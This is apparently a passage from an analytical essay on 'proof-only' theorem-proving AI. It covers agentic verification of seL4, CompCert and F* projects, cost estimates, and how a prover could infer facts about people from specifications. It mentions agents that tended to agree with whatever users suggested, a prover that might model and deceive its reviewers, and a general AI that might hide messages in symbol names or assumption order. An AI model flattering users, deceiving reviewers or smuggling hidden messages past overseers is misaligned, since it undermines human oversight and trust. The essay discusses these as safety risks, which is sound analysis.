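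In *Agentic Proof Automation*, Xu and Odersky (2026) did more of the specification work themselves. They wanted to prove the correctness of a system that tracks which resources a program may use. People wrote the definitions, the main theorems and sometimes a sketch of the proof, and general-purpose agents did most of the rest. The agents succeeded at 87% of 189 tasks, and 16% of the tasks needed human intervention. One agent wrote a 240-line proof from a one-line request, running Lean 18 times to find and correct its mistakes. The agents were less useful for designing the system because they tended to agree with whatever the person suggested.

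Larger projects followed. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter of the manual for F*, a programming language with a built-in prover, describes a verified garbage collector, which reclaims memory a program no longer needs. Agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of code and proof for it, and it can replace the standard one in the language OCaml. They also wrote more than 100,000 lines for a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, and it works with the widely used OpenSSL.

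### Specialised provers and general models

| Work | AI | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Small model trained on seL4 proofs | Theorem statements and the proof library | 77.6% of theorems, 36.2% of proof lines |
| Zhang and colleagues (AutoReal) | Small model trained on seL4 proofs | Theorem statements and the lemmas from human proofs | 52% of theorems |
| Klaus and colleagues | Specialised Lean provers | Specifications, invariants and choice of assumptions | Two theorems by Aleph |
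| Bursuc and colleagues | General models | Formal specifications | 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the language |
| Theorem Labs | General models | A definition of correct translation, and six solutions | All 1,276 translations |
| Xu and Odersky | General models | Definitions, theorems and some strategies | 87% of 189 tasks |
| Philipp | General models | Directions and review | 49,280 proof obligations |

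None of these systems is a proof-only AI. Even the small seL4 provers began as general language models trained on ordinary text and code. But the 7-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues proved none of the theorems until it was also trained on seL4 proofs. It then proved 59.8% with the same search method and without Sledgehammer.

Sledgehammer comes closest to a proof-only AI, since it selects formal facts and passes them to conventional provers. The human proofs of the theorems it solved make up 15.0% of the lines in He's benchmark. A modern proof-only AI should do better than that, but nobody in these studies built one.

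Specialised training can compensate for a model's small size. On a sample of 200 seL4 theorems, He's small model proved 70%, while DeepSeek v3.2, a much larger general model, proved 52% with a similar search, worked examples and Sledgehammer. Two other general models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed on a proof that took people three steps, partly because they cited lemmas that don't exist. They had only the theorem statement and error messages to work from, and couldn't search the project's files.

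Since then, general agents that can search those files and run the prover repeatedly have done most of the largest projects. They wrote the garbage collector, the Lean version of CompCert and the CertiCoq proof. They can break a theorem into lemmas, read comments and follow a proof sketch in English. A proof-only AI could learn to find lemmas, but people would have to write any hints for it as formulas.

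It is unclear how much of the agents' success depends on knowledge of the world. One test could be to replace every name in the seL4 proofs with a meaningless symbol, delete the comments, and give the same agents the same theorems. If their success rate hardly changed, a proof-only AI could probably match them. If it fell sharply, the agents would have been getting useful hints from the names, though these hints might be more about the structure of the proof library than the outside world.

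### seL4's budget with cheaper proofs

Excluding the frameworks and tools, seL4 took about 165 person-months of work. The two refinement proofs took 132 of these, and everything else took 33. The table shows how much work would remain if an AI removed different shares of the proof work.

| Share of proof work removed | Where the share comes from | Proof work left | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
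| None | seL4's accounts | 132 | 165 | None |
| 15.0% | Lines covered by Sledgehammer | 112 | 145 | 1.1-fold |
| 36.2% | Lines covered by He's system | 84 | 117 | 1.4-fold |
| 79.8% | He's average per theorem | 27 | 60 | 2.8-fold |
| 100% | A perfect prover | 0 | 33 | 5-fold |

The third row is a better estimate for He and colleagues' system than the fourth, given how they calculated the 79.8%. The last row is the limit for any prover, because the other 33 person-months are not proof work. CompCert would have a similar limit if effort were proportional to lines, because 76% of its lines were proof and removing the proof work would cut the total effort to about a quarter.

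A fivefold saving would matter a great deal. Building seL4 conventionally, without proof, would have taken an estimated 48 person-months under a standard cost model. If the proofs had required no human work, the verified kernel would have taken less effort than that.

These totals omit the 108 person-months spent on frameworks, tools and libraries, an unknown part of which was proof. With that work included, a prover would have cut the whole project from 273 person-months to 141 if it could have done none of that work, or to 33 if it could have done all of it. The saving therefore lies between just under twofold and eightfold. The fivefold limit is more relevant for a team that can reuse the frameworks, tools and libraries on another kernel.

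A system that wrote the proofs would also save work each time the kernel changed. When the seL4 team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces to an early version, the design and programming took several person-months and the new verification took 18 to 24 person-months.

Choosing what to prove can save as much work as automating the proofs. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving confidentiality directly for the C code would have taken at least 240 person-months, almost six times the 40.7 it took to prove it for the abstract specification. A system that wrote the new proofs would have halved those 40.7 person-months, and would have saved more if it had also repaired the older proofs.

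### Decisions that a prover leaves to people

Counting all 132 person-months as proof overstates how much work a prover could remove, because some of that time went into correcting the specifications and the code. The two seL4 proofs exposed roughly 430 bugs and undocumented limits, and for each one somebody had to decide what the kernel should do or which description was wrong.

There is no record of how long these decisions took. At half a day each and 20 working days a month, they would add about 11 person-months to the 33, and removing the proof work would reduce the total effort just under fourfold instead of fivefold. At two days each, they would add 43, and the reduction would be little more than twofold. The lower estimate seems more likely because many of the faults were typos that took minutes to correct, but a change to the design could take much longer.

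The same thing happens with AI provers. Xu and Odersky asked an agent to repair a proof that a program step still works after the system hides every resource the step isn't supposed to use. The agent found that the theorem was false because the rules, which people had written, let a program read any changeable memory cell, including hidden ones. The agent explained which condition was missing, and the person agreed and told it to change the rules.

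A proof-only AI could have returned a counterexample, a program that reads a hidden cell, but somebody would have had to work out that the rules were wrong and not the theorem.

Some counterexamples come from mistakes in preparing the task. He and colleagues found counterexamples while searching for proofs of 23 of 241 unproved theorems. They think the program that extracted these theorems from the seL4 files had usually dropped an assumption. A better prover could not have proved such theorems, though it could have reported the problem sooner.

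### Specification and review as the remaining work

The two seL4 specifications took seven person-months, or 4% of the project's 165. If the proofs had taken no human effort, the project would have taken 33 person-months, and the same seven would have been 21% of it. Specification might well take longer without manual proofs, because people who spend years proving theorems about a specification get to know it thoroughly, and nobody has to read it that closely if a prover succeeds on the first attempt.

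Philipp expects the bottleneck to move from writing software to specifying it correctly and reviewing the specification against the published standard. F* warns that agents can produce far more than people can review, and advises designers to choose abstractions that people can understand. In the port of CompCert to Lean, reviewing and repairing statements already used more tokens than rebuilding the proofs.

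Reusing specifications, as Theorem Labs did, reduces this work. Philipp suggests that standards bodies should also publish formal versions of their standards, so that each software team doesn't have to write its own. A formal standard for FrodoKEM would have let a prover catch the wrong number of bits.

Most systems are harder to specify than a kernel, so eliminating the proof work would remove a smaller share of the total effort. If a system resembled seL4 in every way except that its specifications took 70 person-months instead of seven, the total would be 228 person-months. Eliminating the proof work would reduce that to 96, a factor of about 2.4. A whole web browser has no agreed specification, so there is not yet a proof task to reduce. Reducing proof work would still help with the parts of a browser that people can specify, such as its cryptographic library.

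## What specifications tell a prover about the world

A proof-only AI starts out knowing nothing about machines or people, but most of the specifications that make it useful describe one or the other. Learning from them is allowed under the definition, which rules out only knowledge beyond the formal statements. However, the reasons for keeping the AI ignorant apply to this knowledge too. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a system with a good model of people could manipulate them, and that danger is the same whether the model came from novels or from specifications.

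Nobody seems to have measured how much a prover learns from the statements it receives, so for now people can only reason about how it might gain knowledge. The closest experiments all used language models trained on ordinary text.

### Formulas, names and the order of tasks

Some specifications include explicit facts about the world. A prover that receives Arm's formal definition of the Arm instruction set doesn't have to infer the size of a machine word or the effect of an instruction. A satellite controller's specification would probably include the law of gravity. A prover can also learn from deadlines. If a robot has 30 seconds to respond and its processor runs a billion cycles a second, the prover can infer that a response within 30 billion cycles is soon enough for whatever the robot is dealing with.

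A prover can also learn about the world from names and comments. Files in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, typically open with a year and the authors' names, and explain their contents in English. A program can delete comments and replace names before training starts. This might barely reduce performance on small tasks, since adding English descriptions gave no significant benefit in the vericoding experiment. The prover could still learn from the selection of material. If a library has thousands of theorems about 64-bit numbers and none about 61-bit numbers, that is evidence about the machines its authors use.

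The third source is the order in which tasks arrive. Suppose a prover returns the Warsaw counterexample, an aircraft moving on the runway with no wheel pulses, and then receives the same problem with an assumption that excludes it. That is evidence that its users consider the case impossible. Over hundreds of tasks, the prover could also learn which constants recur and which mistakes people tend to correct. Resetting it after every task would prevent this, but would also erase useful lemmas. If people save the lemmas and supply them again, they also give back some of the information about earlier tasks.

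### A controller with its names removed

The chemical plant's cooling controller is small enough to show what renaming hides. Call the temperature a, the thermometer reading b and the cooling c, and let n count the minutes. If the cooling never fails, the whole problem is:

- a(0) ≤ 125
- |b(n) − a(n)| ≤ 2
- c(n) if and only if b(n) ≥ 120
- if c(n), then a(n+1) ≤ a(n)
- if not c(n), then a(n+1) ≤ a(n) + 3
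- to prove: a(n) ≤ 130 for every n

| What remains | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The limit on a(n+1) depends on a(n) | Some quantity changes step by step |
| An exact rule fixes c, but a has only upper limits | Somebody designed c, and a belongs to something they don't fully control |
| The rule for c uses b, which can differ from a by 2 | The controller can't observe a exactly |
| The goal is 130, although the assumptions imply 125 | The writer left a safety margin |
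| 120, 125 and 130 are all multiples of 5 | The writer may count in tens |

Nothing in these six lines indicates that they are about heat, chemistry or minutes. They could also describe a water tank with a gauge accurate to 2 centimetres and a pump that stops the water from rising.

An engineer can also hide the numbers by replacing them with symbols: A for the starting limit, B for the reading that starts the cooling, s for the thermometer error, r for the rise without cooling and L for the temperature limit. The engineer asks for a proof that a never exceeds L whenever A ≤ L and B + s + r ≤ L, and then checks privately that 125 ≤ 130 and 120 + 2 + 3 ≤ 130. This removes the last two rows of the table but leaves the first three. The seL4 team did something similar, for a different reason, when it made its proofs rely on general properties of *maxIRQ* instead of the value 187.

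A processor is much harder to disguise. Even with every register and instruction renamed, its specification still describes numbered storage cells, arithmetic that wraps round at a power of two, and a rule for choosing the next step. The theory of computation is part of mathematics, so a system that knew only mathematics could recognise a computer, though it would have no comparable theory of people.

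### How much a reasoner could infer

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a very intelligent system could learn a great deal from very little data. In his story, stars flicker in a pattern of 4,194,304 bits, and ten years later they flicker in a different one. The people of Earth work out that the patterns are pictures of a universe with different physics, and they form a good theory of its laws from two or three pictures. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore, at best, narrow a million equally likely possibilities to one.

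Specifications are long by this standard. The two seL4 specifications total 17,900 lines. At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, that is about 5.7 million bits, more than the story's first picture contains, though compression would shrink both.

But Yudkowsky also says that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and seL4's specification, which has a great deal to do with processors, has very little to do with anybody's language, fears or habits. The blogger titotal also disputes his apple example, replying that two apples filmed side by side fall at the same rate and don't move towards each other. To a system that didn't know about the Earth, this would be evidence against the idea that masses attract. A defender can answer that the system might guess that there is an enormous body outside the picture. It would then have to compare that guess with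 many others that fit the same frames.

The people in the story also know about physics, computers and evolution before the first star flickers. A proof-only AI would start with less. It might infer that some kind of designer wrote its tasks, but many different psychologies would fit that conclusion, and deceiving a particular reviewer takes much more specific knowledge. This is a reason to expect the AI to be slow to build a model of people, though a vastly more capable system might still succeed.

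*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, considers an "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A proof-only AI is a narrower kind of oracle, since it takes only formulas as input and gives answers that a proof checker can test. The difference shrinks as people describe more of the world in the formulas.

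### Experiments with missing knowledge

An early experiment found that replacing a name doesn't always hide what it refers to. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of five well-known cities with labels such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 on examples that gave only the distances and directions between these cities and others whose names were kept. Every named city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled city it was paired with. After about 5,000 examples for each label, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical food of the city's country.

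In another task, the examples showed a mix of input-output pairs from two unnamed functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, so the models had no labels to attach what they learned to. They identified the two functions more often than chance, but still did poorly.

GPT-3.5 succeeded with the cities because it already knew where Sydney was and what people eat in Paris. If numbers had replaced every city's name, a system that knew only mathematics could have worked out from enough accurate distances that the points lay on a sphere with a radius of about 6,400 units, but not which point was Paris. Renaming should therefore be much more effective at keeping a proof-only AI ignorant than at keeping a general model ignorant.

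Training on the examples also mattered. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt, without letting the model reason step by step, it essentially failed to identify the cities. Current models usually reason at length, so this result may underestimate what they could infer from a single long specification.

Developers can keep a subject out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology. The stricter of its filters dropped any document with two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of two biology tests, and their scores in other subjects did not clearly fall. The models also resisted relearning the missing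 knowledge when trained on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

Despite this ignorance, the filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that O'Brien and colleagues wrote from the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. A specification would probably have the same effect on a prover. A system that had never encountered a cache could reason about one once somebody sent it a definition, but a reset would then remove that knowledge.

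Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. The developers of a proof-only AI could avoid much of this error by starting with formal libraries and adding to them instead of filtering the web.

Models trained only on old books show how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of even a deliberately limited collection. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. The Decoder reports that later events surprise the model much more than earlier ones, as they should, but that keeping newer knowledge out of the old texts was a problem. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), talkie's developers avoided using modern AI systems to read the scanned pages because those systems can insert present-day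 facts. The paper also notes that telling a current model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove its later knowledge.

It is also difficult to check that a model doesn't know something. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and treats a correct answer about an event after a model's training cutoff as a sign of leakage. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account that slipped into the data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes learned things that seemed to be absent from their training data, such as basic French.

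Other models fail to recover a missing concept at all. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes one trained on Classical Chinese. When asked about the internet, it wrote fluently about manufacturing quotas in the language of Qing dynasty officials, and it explained Bitcoin through ancient rules for ritual jade. However, a detailed specification would give a model much more to work with than a single unfamiliar word.

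### Usefulness and ignorance

A prover that worked only on number theory and sorting routines could remain ignorant of the world, but it would do little to protect anyone's computers. To rule out attacks like Spectre, a prover needs a model of the processor's speculative execution and caches, and the same model would let it find such attacks. If the prover runs on the kind of processor and kernel described in its specifications, they also give it a description of the system that confines it.

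Specifications for AI safety would reveal more about the world. In the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, a proof that an AI system won't harm people needs a world model that covers how people behave and a definition of harm that covers what they value. Kumar and Garrabrant most wanted to keep this kind of knowledge from a prover.

Some valuable tasks avoid the conflict. In the DNA-screening example, the prover can show that the machine refuses close matches to the sequences on any list it is given, so nobody has to show the prover a list of dangerous sequences. Engineers can also split a proof between separate copies of the prover. CompCert's proof suits this approach because a copy working on register allocation needs definitions of only the languages on either side of that pass, and only copies working on the last passes need a description of the processor. Somebody would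 have to choose the statements that connect the pieces.

Neither method helps much when a proof depends on particular facts about people. No moving car is safe if pedestrians might do anything, so engineers have to tell the prover something about how pedestrians actually behave.

### Who writes the specifications

If a general AI writes the specifications, the proof-only AI no longer replaces general AI. The general AI needs the knowledge about people and machines that the prover was meant to do without, and users have to trust that its specifications match what they asked for. Using a narrow prover doesn't make the proofs more trustworthy either, because a proof checker checks every proof the same way, whichever system wrote it.

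The combination might still be worthwhile if writing specifications takes a much less capable AI than finding proofs. Developers could then use a modest general model to write the specifications and reserve the most powerful search for a prover that has little information about the world. Nobody has tested whether specifications are that much easier to write. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained to write postconditions was cheap to run, but most of its alarms were false.

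A general AI in this role would also control what the prover learns. It could hide messages in the names it chose or the order in which it listed assumptions. A simple program could rename the symbols and sort the assumptions, but it could not detect facts that the proof didn't need. A human reviewer would have to check for those in addition to everything else.

If people write the specifications themselves, their time limits how much can be proved, however fast the prover is. Hiding information about the world from the prover would take some of that time. A program can rename symbols, but specialists would have to generalise the theorems, divide the proofs and decide which facts to leave out.
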